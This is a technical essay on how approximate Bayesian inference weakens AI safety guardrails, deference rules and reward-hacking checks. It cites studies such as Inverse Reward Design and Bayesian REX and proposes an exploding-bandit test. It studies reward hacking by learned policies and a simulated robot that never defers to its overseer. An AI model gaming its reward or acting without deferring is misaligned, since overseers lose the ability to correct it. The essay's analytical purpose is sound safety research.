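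Some reward models use a Laplace approximation, which places a Gaussian around a single fitted solution. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies one to a trained reward model and penalises responses whose scores are uncertain. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) says this kind of uncertainty reduces overoptimization. Its own method uses variational inference to infer a posterior over rewards from a few examples. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when either the reward model or the human preferences are uncertain.

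Penalties and discounts of this kind help only when the approximation represents the uncertainty. A Gaussian centred on one solution cannot represent a separate group of reward functions that fit the data equally well. If the functions it does represent all assign too high a reward to a bad response, there is no disagreement to penalise.

### A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) used a posterior over rewards to protect a robot from its designer's oversights. The designer writes a reward function for an environment with dirt, grass and targets. The robot is then tested on a map where 5% of the cells are lava, which the designer forgot to penalise.

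The method treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. Two reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in training are about equally plausible, even if only one penalises lava. The robot samples reward functions from the posterior and chooses the path with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Robots that took the written reward literally sometimes drove through lava. Robots that used the posterior largely avoided it, but they would also avoid unfamiliar things that were good, such as a pot of gold.

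Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could not compute the exact posterior because it requires an integral over every reward function the designer could have written, and each one requires solving a separate planning problem. They compared two approximations, one that estimated the integral from a sample and one that used a simpler formula from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. Both helped, so a safety mechanism can work with an approximate posterior. But the experiment cannot show what either approximation lost, because there was no exact posterior to compare them with.

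The robots did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target. A linear reward function then had to account for behaviour that depended non-linearly on the observations. This is closer to a gap in the prior than to support loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method needs a prior that covers a reasonable approximation of the true reward, and that describing terrain by its colour values would probably violate this condition.

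A comparison in their appendix is more directly relevant to sampling. It tested a robot that found the worst reward function separately for each step against one that found a single worst reward function for the whole path. The step-by-step method was much more robust. They suggest this is because the whole-path method needs one sampled reward function that captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once.

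Suppose a path crosses three unfamiliar terrains, and an independent 10% of the posterior heavily penalises each one. In 50 samples, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one sample penalises any given terrain, but only a 5% chance that at least one penalises all three. The whole-path method could therefore miss the combination of all three penalties, which has a posterior probability of 0.1%.

However, choosing the worst case at each step would be more cautious even with an exact posterior, because adding up the lowest reward at each step never gives more than the lowest total reward. Some of the improvement may have come from this extra caution. Increasing the number of samples while keeping the planning rule fixed would show how much the sampling contributed.

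### Fast sampling from a narrow class

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian REX, a method that learns rewards for Atari games from 12 ranked demonstrations. It first trains a network to summarise each game screen as 64 features, then freezes the network. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, so a Markov chain explores only 64 weights. A laptop can produce 100,000 samples in about five minutes, whereas standard Bayesian methods need more than 10 hours on a powerful graphics processor for a single sample. Restricting the reward to these features gives zero prior probability to any reward that depends on something they leave out.

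Brown and colleagues used the posterior to check policies for reward hacking. They calculated each policy's total reward under every sampled reward function and took the 5th percentile as a cautious estimate. One test policy never presses a button. It scores zero, but in some games it survives for a very long time, so a learned reward function may wrongly rate it highly.

They also ran the check with two rougher approximations: an ensemble of five networks, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen weights. The table gives the 5th percentile for the idle player and for D, the best of four partly trained players. The scales differ between methods, so only the two numbers within a cell are comparable.

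| Game | Bayesian REX (D / idle) | Ensemble (D / idle) | Dropout (D / idle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 31.5 / −1,557 | −304 / −5,644 | 11.0 / −3,386 |
| Breakout | 6.2 / 1.0 | −2,140 / −95,987 | 28.5 / 3,912 |
| Enduro | 193 / −31.7 | 270 / −3,876 | 422 / 850 |
| Seaquest | 25.3 / 843 | −837 / −28,210 | 214 / 10,479 |
| Space Invaders | 63.8 / 3.8 | 9.0 / −312 | 15.6 / −8.6 |

Bayesian REX ranked the idle player below D in four of five games. The ensemble did so in all five, and dropout in only two. The ensemble was less reliable at ranking ordinary play. In Beam Rider, for example, it ranked D below the weakest of the four players, although D scored almost six times as much.

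The table does not isolate the effect of the inference method, because the networks were also trained differently. In Breakout, the idle player also ran for 7,000 steps in the Bayesian REX test but 99,994 in the others. None of the three methods was exact, although a long Markov chain over 64 weights may come close to exact inference within its own narrow class of models.

In Seaquest, Bayesian REX rated the idle player far above D. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked segment of idle play and ran the Markov chain again, the idle player's 5th percentile fell from 843 to −578. The prior therefore included reward functions that penalise idleness. Before the extra demonstration, the sampler may have missed them, or they may have had less than 5% of the posterior probability. In the second case, up to 10,000 of the 200,000 samples could have given the idle player a very low score without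 affecting the 5th percentile. Checking the lowest scores in the sample would help distinguish these explanations.

In another Beam Rider test, a failure appeared after optimisation. A player trained on a reward from Bayesian REX scored 649 points in 2,000 steps, while one trained on the true game score got 2,135. Yet the first player had the higher 5th percentile of return under the sampled reward functions, at 38.1 compared with 19.5. It had learned behaviour that was overrated under nearly all of them. The cause could be lost hypotheses, missing features or too few demonstrations, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

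### A robot that never defers

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) provides the clearest case of lost hypotheses weakening a safety mechanism. It simulates a robot that infers a person's preferences from past choices, then decides whether to do nothing, act immediately or defer to the person. The simulation used four versions of the robot's posterior: a point estimate, two Gaussian approximations and a skewed distribution. With the point estimate, deferring was never the best option. The other three led to similar decisions, and the skewed distribution came closest to the optimal decision.

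Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the person would block it in the second case. Acting is worth −1.1 on average, doing nothing is worth 0, and deferring is worth 0.9. A robot that keeps only a point estimate, the most probable hypothesis, assigns a value of 1 to both acting and deferring, so it acts without deferring if asking carries even a small penalty.

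The similar results for the other three versions are encouraging, but they do not show what happens when an approximation loses a separate mode. The skewed distribution has a single peak, so a Gaussian centred near it preserves most of the distribution's important features. A point estimate is also the most extreme kind of support loss, and few designers of a Bayesian safety system would rely on one.

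### A direct test with the exploding bandit

A limited literature search found no experiment that runs a credible-set guardrail or a pessimistic agent with both exact and approximate inference. The exploding bandit would be a good place to start, because its exact posterior is easy to calculate and Bengio and colleagues have published their code. The test could work as follows:

1. Generate the arms, hidden vectors and reward noise once, and use them for every method.
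2. At each step, calculate the exact posterior and three or four approximations from the same data.
3. Build a credible set from each, with the same α, and record the highest harm probability in it.
4. Count the arms that an approximation would allow and the exact guardrail would reject.

Truncation and particle filtering can both omit the true vector. Keeping the most probable vectors of the exact posterior would be too easy a test of truncation. It changes the result only if the list is shorter than the credible set, because whether a vector enters the set depends only on its own probability and those of more probable vectors. A fairer test would fix the list before any data arrive. A random list of 100 vectors omits the true one 90% of the time. A particle filter that draws 1,000 vectors from the prior omits it 38% of the time, even before resampling.

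A mean-field approximation can give almost no probability to one of two equally good explanations. Suppose an arm has ones in only two positions, and ten pulls give an average reward of exactly 1. The exact posterior gives about 49.7% probability to the unknown vector having a one in only the first of those positions, and the same to it having a one in only the second. The best mean-field approximation gives about 98.6% to one possibility and 0.005% to the other. If the favoured possibility is wrong, the approximation can underestimate another arm's average reward by 1. For an arm whose true average equals the explosion limit, the estimated risk under the favoured vectors would be 16% instead of 50%. Two such mistakes would reduce it to 2.3%, and a guardrail with a 10% threshold would allow the arm if α was too large to admit the true vector.

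A Markov chain that changes one position at a time could also get stuck here. To cross between the two possibilities, it must pass through a vector that is only 0.7% as probable. Crossing would take about 1,500 steps on average.

At the start, all the vectors are equally probable, so with α at 0.01, even the exact credible set holds at most 100 of them and leaves out the true one 90% of the time. An α small enough to prevent this would also leave few deaths to count. A better measure would be how often each method underestimates the risk of the most dangerous arms, in the version with random actions and no explosions.

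To separate the effect of support loss from that of a gap in the prior, experimenters could add a control run that removes the true vector from the prior and uses exact inference on the rest. If an approximation with the full prior did about as badly as this control, the prior's broad support would have provided little protection in practice. If the exact guardrail with the full prior also allowed a dangerous arm, the cause would be α or the threshold.

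The standard bandit has no rare hypotheses, because every vector has the same prior. The experimenters could add a cautious copy of each vector, under which one untried arm always explodes, and give the copies a combined prior of one in a million. They could also lengthen the vectors from 10 positions to 20 to see whether the losses grow. That would give about a million vectors, which a computer can still check one by one.

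## Which guarantees can be recovered without exact inference?

A designer who cannot compute the exact posterior can try to put weight back on hypotheses that the approximation may have dropped. Another option is to look for a weaker guarantee, such as a limit on the average prediction error, that holds regardless of which hypotheses were dropped.

### Mixing the prior back in

The simplest repair replaces the approximate posterior q with a mixture of q and the prior:

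q′(h) = (1 − ε) · q(h) + ε · P(h)

Here ε is a small share, such as 1%. The first term cannot be negative, so q′(h*) is at least ε · P(h*), however badly q fits the posterior. If α is below ε · P(h*), the credible set always contains h*. In one respect, this floor is stronger than the one from exact inference, because it holds with certainty instead of with probability 1 − δ.

However, the same inequality applies to every other hypothesis. Any hypothesis with a prior of at least P(h*) also keeps a weight of at least ε · P(h*), even after an observation that is impossible under it, so it always stays in the credible set. In the exploding bandit, all 1,024 hidden vectors have the same prior, so all of them would stay in the set, including the vector of ten ones, under which every arm has its highest possible average reward. Because the set would never change, the guardrail would reject the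 same arms after a thousand pulls as before the first.

The pessimistic agent would do no better. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true rewards always exceed some fixed positive amount, so experience counts against hypotheses that predict zero reward, and the agent eventually stops assigning every plan a worst-case value of zero. But a floor high enough to keep the cautious copy of the truth also keeps the short program that always predicts zero reward. Every plan then has a worst-case value of zero, and the mentor has to choose every action forever.

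### Letting the data remove refuted hypotheses

Statisticians use the same mixture in importance sampling, where Tim Hesterberg named it a defensive mixture in 1995. They draw hypotheses from q′, then weight each draw by

P(h) · P(D | h) / q′(h)

Since q′(h) is at least ε · P(h), this weight is at most P(D | h)/ε. The sampler may still draw a refuted hypothesis, but that hypothesis gets a weight close to zero. A hypothesis that q dropped gets the right weight if the sampler draws it.

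This can repair the earlier approximation that kept a harmless mode at θ = 0 but missed a harmful one at θ = 20, which had 10% of the posterior. If the prior is uniform from −50 to 50 and ε is 10%, about 40 of every 10,000 draws land within two units of 20, and the weighted estimate of the probability of harm is typically within 0.02 of the correct 0.1.

The repair works because the harmful region contains 4% of the prior. If a hypothesis consisted of 50 such numbers, and each had to fall in a region with 4% of its prior, the harmful region would contain only about 10⁻⁷⁰ of the prior. If q has dropped a single hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, a mixture that gives the prior 1% weight needs about 300 million draws for a 95% chance of finding it.

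A floor can also help between batches of data. In the particle filter example, early data favoured a harmless hypothesis, and the filter usually lost the harmful one before later data favoured it by 10⁸ to 1. Suppose the system calculates both weights explicitly and mixes in 1% of the prior between the batches. The harmful hypothesis then has a weight of at least 10⁻⁵, and the later data raise its odds to about 1,000 to 1, the same as under exact inference. But if the system instead replaced ten of the filter's 1,000 particles with fresh draws from the prior, those draws would include the harmful hypothesis only about 1% of the time. A floor on the calculated weight therefore doesn't guarantee that a sample will contain the hypothesis.

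Later data cannot restore the cautious copy's weight in this way, because they never favour the copy over the truth. Suppose the earlier agent has w(μ) = 2⁻²⁰ and c_E = 2⁻¹⁰. Once the data have put nearly all the weight on μ, exact inference gives the copy a weight of about one in a thousand. If the approximation has dropped the copy, a 1% mixture gives it a weight of only 9 × 10⁻¹².

### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

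A system could also start with a short list of hypotheses and add more later, using the rules of Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism. In the silent version, the system can assign a new hypothesis any posterior, and it scales down the others while preserving the ratios between them. In the hybrid version, the catch-all hypothesis has a definite share of the prior, and each new hypothesis takes its prior from that share. The system then calculates the new posterior as if the hypothesis had been on the list from the start.

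*On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) shows that such a system still converges to the truth once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis, provided that only finitely many hypotheses are added later. After the last addition, the system is an ordinary Bayesian with the true hypothesis on its list, so by a classical theorem its probabilities for all future events converge to the true ones.

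Convergence can fail if the additions never stop. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the true hypothesis is already on the list. Now and then, somebody proposes a new hypothesis that predicts tails on the next toss with certainty, and a silent system gives it a posterior of 20%. Even if all the remaining weight is on the true hypothesis, the system puts the chance of tails at 28% instead of 10%. This can happen infinitely often, because the rules allow the system to give every such hypothesis a posterior of 20%.

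The hybrid version limits the total prior of the newcomers, but this is not enough, because a hypothesis written after seeing the data can fit them perfectly. Suppose the coin is fair, and after 30 tosses somebody proposes a hypothesis under which exactly those 30 results were certain. Even if its prior is only a millionth of the fair coin's, it fits the data about a billion times better, so it ends up about 1,000 times more probable. Its prediction for the next toss can still be badly wrong. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's construction, such hypotheses keep arriving, each with half the prior of the last. When the other hypotheses all predict even odds, each newcomer takes more than half of the posterior even if each wait is only one toss longer than the last.

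This also invalidates the lower bound on the posterior probability of h*. The martingale argument assumed that each hypothesis assigned its probabilities before the observation arrived, but these new hypotheses receive credit for observations their proposers had already seen. The same danger exists for any system that shows a language model the data and then asks it for new hypotheses.

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the hybrid version by setting a new hypothesis's likelihood on past observations equal to the probability that the system itself assigned to those observations. The new hypothesis's posterior when it is added then equals its prior relative to the current list, however well it fits the past data. They prove that, with this change, the system's predictions for the next observation converge to the true probabilities once the true hypothesis is on the list, even if the stream of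 new hypotheses depends on the data.

The guardrail's floor can also be recovered. When a newcomer arrives with weight p, the weight of h* is multiplied by 1 − p, so its inverse, W, is multiplied by 1/(1 − p). Multiplying W by 1 − p for every arrival so far cancels these increases, and the result does not increase on average under h*. All the newcomers' weight comes from one limited share of the prior, so the product of the factors 1 − p cannot fall below a fixed positive number. Ville's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of h* never falls below δ times its share of the original prior once h* has joined the list.

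The drawback is slow learning. Even if a correct new theory explains a thousand puzzling old observations, it starts with a small weight and gains more only from new data. The convergence theorem also covers only one step ahead. In the version of the paper in her thesis, de Heide conjectures that convergence extends to all future events but leaves this open. Until somebody proposes h*, its weight is zero and the system has no protection.

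### Competing with the best hypothesis

Some guarantees do not need a true hypothesis at all. Suppose a system predicts with the full Bayesian mixture of its hypotheses, and h has prior w. The probability that the mixture gives to the data is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each hypothesis, so it is at least the term for h:

M(D) ≥ w · P(D | h)

Taking negative logarithms gives the log-loss bound used earlier with Putnam's argument, now in nats:

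loss of the mixture ≤ loss of h + ln(1/w)

The inequality holds for every sequence of data, including one that an opponent chooses. With 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses, the mixture's total loss is never more than 6.9 nats above that of the best hypothesis in hindsight, which averages to at most 0.0007 nats per prediction over 10,000 predictions. Researchers in this field call the hypotheses "experts" and the excess loss "regret".

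The bound extends to some other measures of error. For squared error on a quantity between 0 and 1, the total regret of a suitable weighted average is at most 2 · ln(1/w).

Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, extend such bounds to experts that arrive during the task. Their basic method treats a new expert as if it had made the system's own past predictions, the same idea that Sterkenburg and de Heide borrowed. Each expert i gets an entry weight πᵢ. These weights do not have to add up to one, so the designer need not know how many experts will come. With log loss, the system's regret relative to expert i, from the time it entered, is at most the logarithm of

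(sum of all entry weights so far) / πᵢ

The choice of weights determines which experts get the best guarantee. Suppose ten experts arrive at every step for a million steps. The table compares equal entry weights with weights that fall in proportion to the step number. It also gives the floor from the adjusted martingale argument at that point if the expert in question is h* and δ is 1%. The floor is δ divided by the exponential of the regret bound.

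| Step at which the expert enters | Equal weights: regret bound | Equal weights: floor | Falling weights: regret bound | Falling weights: floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.1 nats | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 nats | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 16.1 nats | 10⁻⁹ | 11.9 nats | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1,000,000 | 16.1 nats | 10⁻⁹ | 18.8 nats | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

A forecaster would hardly notice the difference between 5 and 16 nats over a million steps, but a guardrail would have to lower α by a factor of 70,000. Both floors keep falling as experts arrive, because the newcomers are not limited to a fixed share of the prior. With falling weights, the floor drops very slowly, since the sum of the weights grows only with the logarithm of time. The system has to update one weight per expert at each step, which means ten million weights by the end of this example.

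Mourtada and Maillard also consider a world in which the best expert changes. Their method for this case mixes a share of the entry weights back in after every update, so that an expert which has done badly can recover quickly when it begins to do well. With equal entry weights and a share of 1/t at step t, the extra loss relative to any sequence that switches experts k times is at most

(k + 1) · ln M + (k + 1) · ln T

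for M experts and T steps. With 1,000 experts, 10,000 steps and one switch, that is 32 nats. Because the share falls over time, refuted hypotheses can eventually leave a guardrail's credible set, but the protection for h* weakens at the same rate.

Regret bounds only cover predictions of outcomes that the system observes. If two hypotheses agree on all past data but disagree about an untried action, a system that drops one of them suffers no extra loss. The bounds also limit only the total extra loss, so they allow a single terrible prediction. With 1,000 experts, a bound of 6.9 nats allows the system to give a probability of 0.1% to an explosion that one expert predicted with certainty.

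Approximation weakens the guarantee further. If the system mixes only the hypotheses it has kept, the inequality compares the system only with the best of those, and a dropped hypothesis could have predicted far better.

### Bounds that hold for any q

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, apply directly to an approximate posterior. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose each hypothesis has a loss between 0 and 1 on each example, and the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution. Let L(q) be the expected loss on a new example from that distribution when the system draws its hypothesis from q, and L̂(q) the corresponding average on the training data. In a form due to Andreas Maurer, the bound states that with probability at least 1 − δ, for every q at once,

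L(q) ≤ L̂(q) + √( (KL(q || P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The designer must choose the prior P before seeing the data, but it does not have to support the true hypothesis.

The bound holds for every q because of an inequality that relates averages under q to averages under P. For any function f of the hypothesis,

average of f under q ≤ KL(q || P) + ln(average of exp(f) under P)

Only the divergence and the left-hand side depend on q. In the proof, f is 2n times the squared gap between a hypothesis's expected loss and its training loss. The average of exp(f) under the prior, which does not depend on the data, has an expected value of at most 2√n, so it exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality therefore limits the gap for every q at once, including any q chosen using the data.

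PAC-Bayes gives a useful bound even for a point estimate. If q puts all its weight on one hypothesis with a prior of 2⁻²⁰, the divergence is ln(2²⁰), or about 13.9. With 10,000 examples and δ at 5%, the expected loss is at most 0.033 above the training loss. This q drops every other hypothesis, so it doesn't satisfy the multiplicative lower bound for any positive c. The PAC-Bayes bound still applies because it uses the divergence from q to the prior, which stays finite when q omits hypotheses.

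The same tolerance makes the bound a poor substitute for the guardrail theorem. It limits the average loss on examples like those in training, so it can hold even if q is wrong about every instance of a rare danger. A designer could define the loss as 1 when the guardrail approves a harmful action and 0 otherwise. But certifying that the rate of such approvals is below one in a million would take about 26 million labelled examples without a mistake, even for the same simple hypothesis and with the sharper bound that applies when the training loss is zero. To label the examples, the designer would need to know whether each approved action was harmful. If an agent then searches for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves, the new examples no longer come from the training distribution, so the bound does not cover them.

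Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, also works with any model. The designer sets aside some examples and scores how badly the model predicted each true outcome. With 99 scores, the 90th smallest becomes the threshold. For a new input, the system returns the set of outcomes whose scores are no higher than the threshold. If the new example and the 99 old ones were equally likely to have come in any order, the score of the new example's true outcome is equally likely to have any rank among the hundred, so the set contains that outcome at least 90% of the time.

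This guarantee is again an average over all inputs. If 5% of inputs are dangerous, the sets could miss the true outcome on all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall. Actions chosen by an agent also break the assumption about order, unless the designer can correct for how the agent chose them.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, weakens the realizability assumption so that some hypothesis must describe the world correctly but not completely. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and it is correct if the set contains the true distribution. For example, a hypothesis could be that a boiler explodes within ten minutes whenever the pressure passes a limit, with no constraint on the weather.

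The agent judges a plan by its lowest expected reward over the distributions in the set. Suppose that, under a correct hypothesis, machine A's average payout can change at any time within the range 0.4 to 0.9, while machine B's is always 0.5. The worst case is 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, so the agent prefers B. If the class of hypotheses is learnable, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to 0.5 or exceeds it, even though the agent does not know in advance which hypothesis is correct. The theory does not guarantee the 0.9 that A might have paid.

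This could let a safety proof tolerate much larger approximation errors. The earlier 1,000-bit model had a prior of about 10⁻³⁰¹, whereas a 50-bit law about boilers has a prior of about 10⁻¹⁵, so an approximation is much less likely to lose the law. But the prior still has to support a correct partial hypothesis, and the approximation still has to keep it. Also, if a partial hypothesis leaves an action's consequences open, its worst case is a disaster, so a cautious agent would avoid that action even if it were harmless.

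In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved regret bounds for a general version of the problem in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Each model assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every decision, and an adversary who knows the history picks from the set. The upper and lower bounds do not match, but they are close enough to determine which model classes an agent can learn with regret bounded by a power of time with exponent less than 1. The bounds improve on earlier ones in two special cases, one of which is reinforcement learning with a finite table of states. Appel and Kosoy do not address computational efficiency.

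Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning*, from the same year, studies a simpler problem in which both hypotheses and predictions can allow several labels. A prediction is wrong if it leaves out the actual label or includes one that the true hypothesis forbids. She proved that, up to logarithmic factors, the lowest achievable number of mistakes over N rounds is either constant, proportional to √N or proportional to N, depending on the hypothesis class. Having the true hypothesis in the class is therefore not enough to keep mistakes rare.

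Computing the worst case can take a lot of computation. With a finite table of states, the agent can solve a small optimisation problem for each state-action pair if the uncertainty about each pair is independent of the rest. Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues showed in 2013 that even evaluating a fixed plan can be NP-hard without that independence. Robust planning methods from the 2000s are tractable but assume the agent already knows all the transition probabilities approximately. Cohen and Hutter object that an agent could learn these probabilities only by observing every failure it is supposed to avoid.

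Catastrophes cause a similar problem for regret bounds. Suppose an action is the best choice under one hypothesis and causes permanent ruin under another, and the agent can find out which is correct only by trying it. The agent may be ruined if it tries the action, and may lose reward forever if it never does. As Cohen and Hutter note, such traps rule out regret bounds in general environments. A learnable class of environments has to exclude traps or give the agent another source of information, such as a mentor.

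### Deferring when every hypothesis fits badly

A system could hand control to a person when none of its remaining hypotheses explains the data. The posterior weights alone cannot trigger this. Bengio and colleagues point out that when h* is missing from the class and observations are independent, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from h*. One of these can get nearly all the weight even if it predicts badly.

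The system therefore needs to compare its hypotheses with a predictor outside its list. Let R be any predictor that gives a probability to each observation before it arrives. If h* is true, the ratio R(D) / P(D | h*) starts at one and does not increase on average, for the same reason as W. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The system can therefore defer once R(D) is at least 1/δ times P(D | h) for every hypothesis h on the list. As long as h* stays on the list, the probability that the system ever defers needlessly is at most δ, because R(D) would also have to reach 1/δ times P(D | h*).

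The rule handles the earlier example in which a coin is fair but the prior contains only coins that land heads 90% or 10% of the time. Suppose R is Laplace's rule of succession. After 12 tosses with six heads, R has assigned the sequence about 157 times the probability that either coin in the prior gives it, so with δ at 1% the system defers.

The choice of R limits what the system can detect. By Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can detect every computable pattern, and Laplace's rule misses even a simple alternation between heads and tails. A sensitive R causes unnecessary deferrals when h* is missing but a good substitute remains. If the only hypothesis is a fair coin and the true chance of heads is 51%, Laplace's rule will typically trigger a deferral after about 50,000 tosses, even if the error makes no difference to safety.

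Cohen and Hutter's agent decides whether to defer by comparing expected rewards, not by checking how well its models fit the data. If the approximation has dropped the hypotheses that made the worst case bad, the agent becomes less likely to defer. A check for poor fit could detect some of these losses. A 2019 result by Kosoy, which Cohen and Hutter cite, bounds regret in environments with traps when the agent has an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the true one. If an approximation removes the true model from that set, the bound is no longer guaranteed.

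After the system defers, it is safer for the mentor to choose the action than to approve one that the system proposes. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor acting alone would never take those actions by accident.

No rule based on fit can detect the loss of the true hypothesis, h*, if a surviving hypothesis agrees with h* on all past data, because any lead R has over the survivor is the same as its lead over h*. If only h* predicts harm from an untried action, the system takes that action without deferring, and the poor fit becomes visible only when the harm occurs.

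A stricter rule would cover this case by letting the system take only actions it has already seen the mentor take in the same state. Cohen and Hutter think this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex one, the same state almost never occurs twice, so the system would defer nearly all the time. If the environment changes, even an action that was safe for the mentor may no longer be safe.
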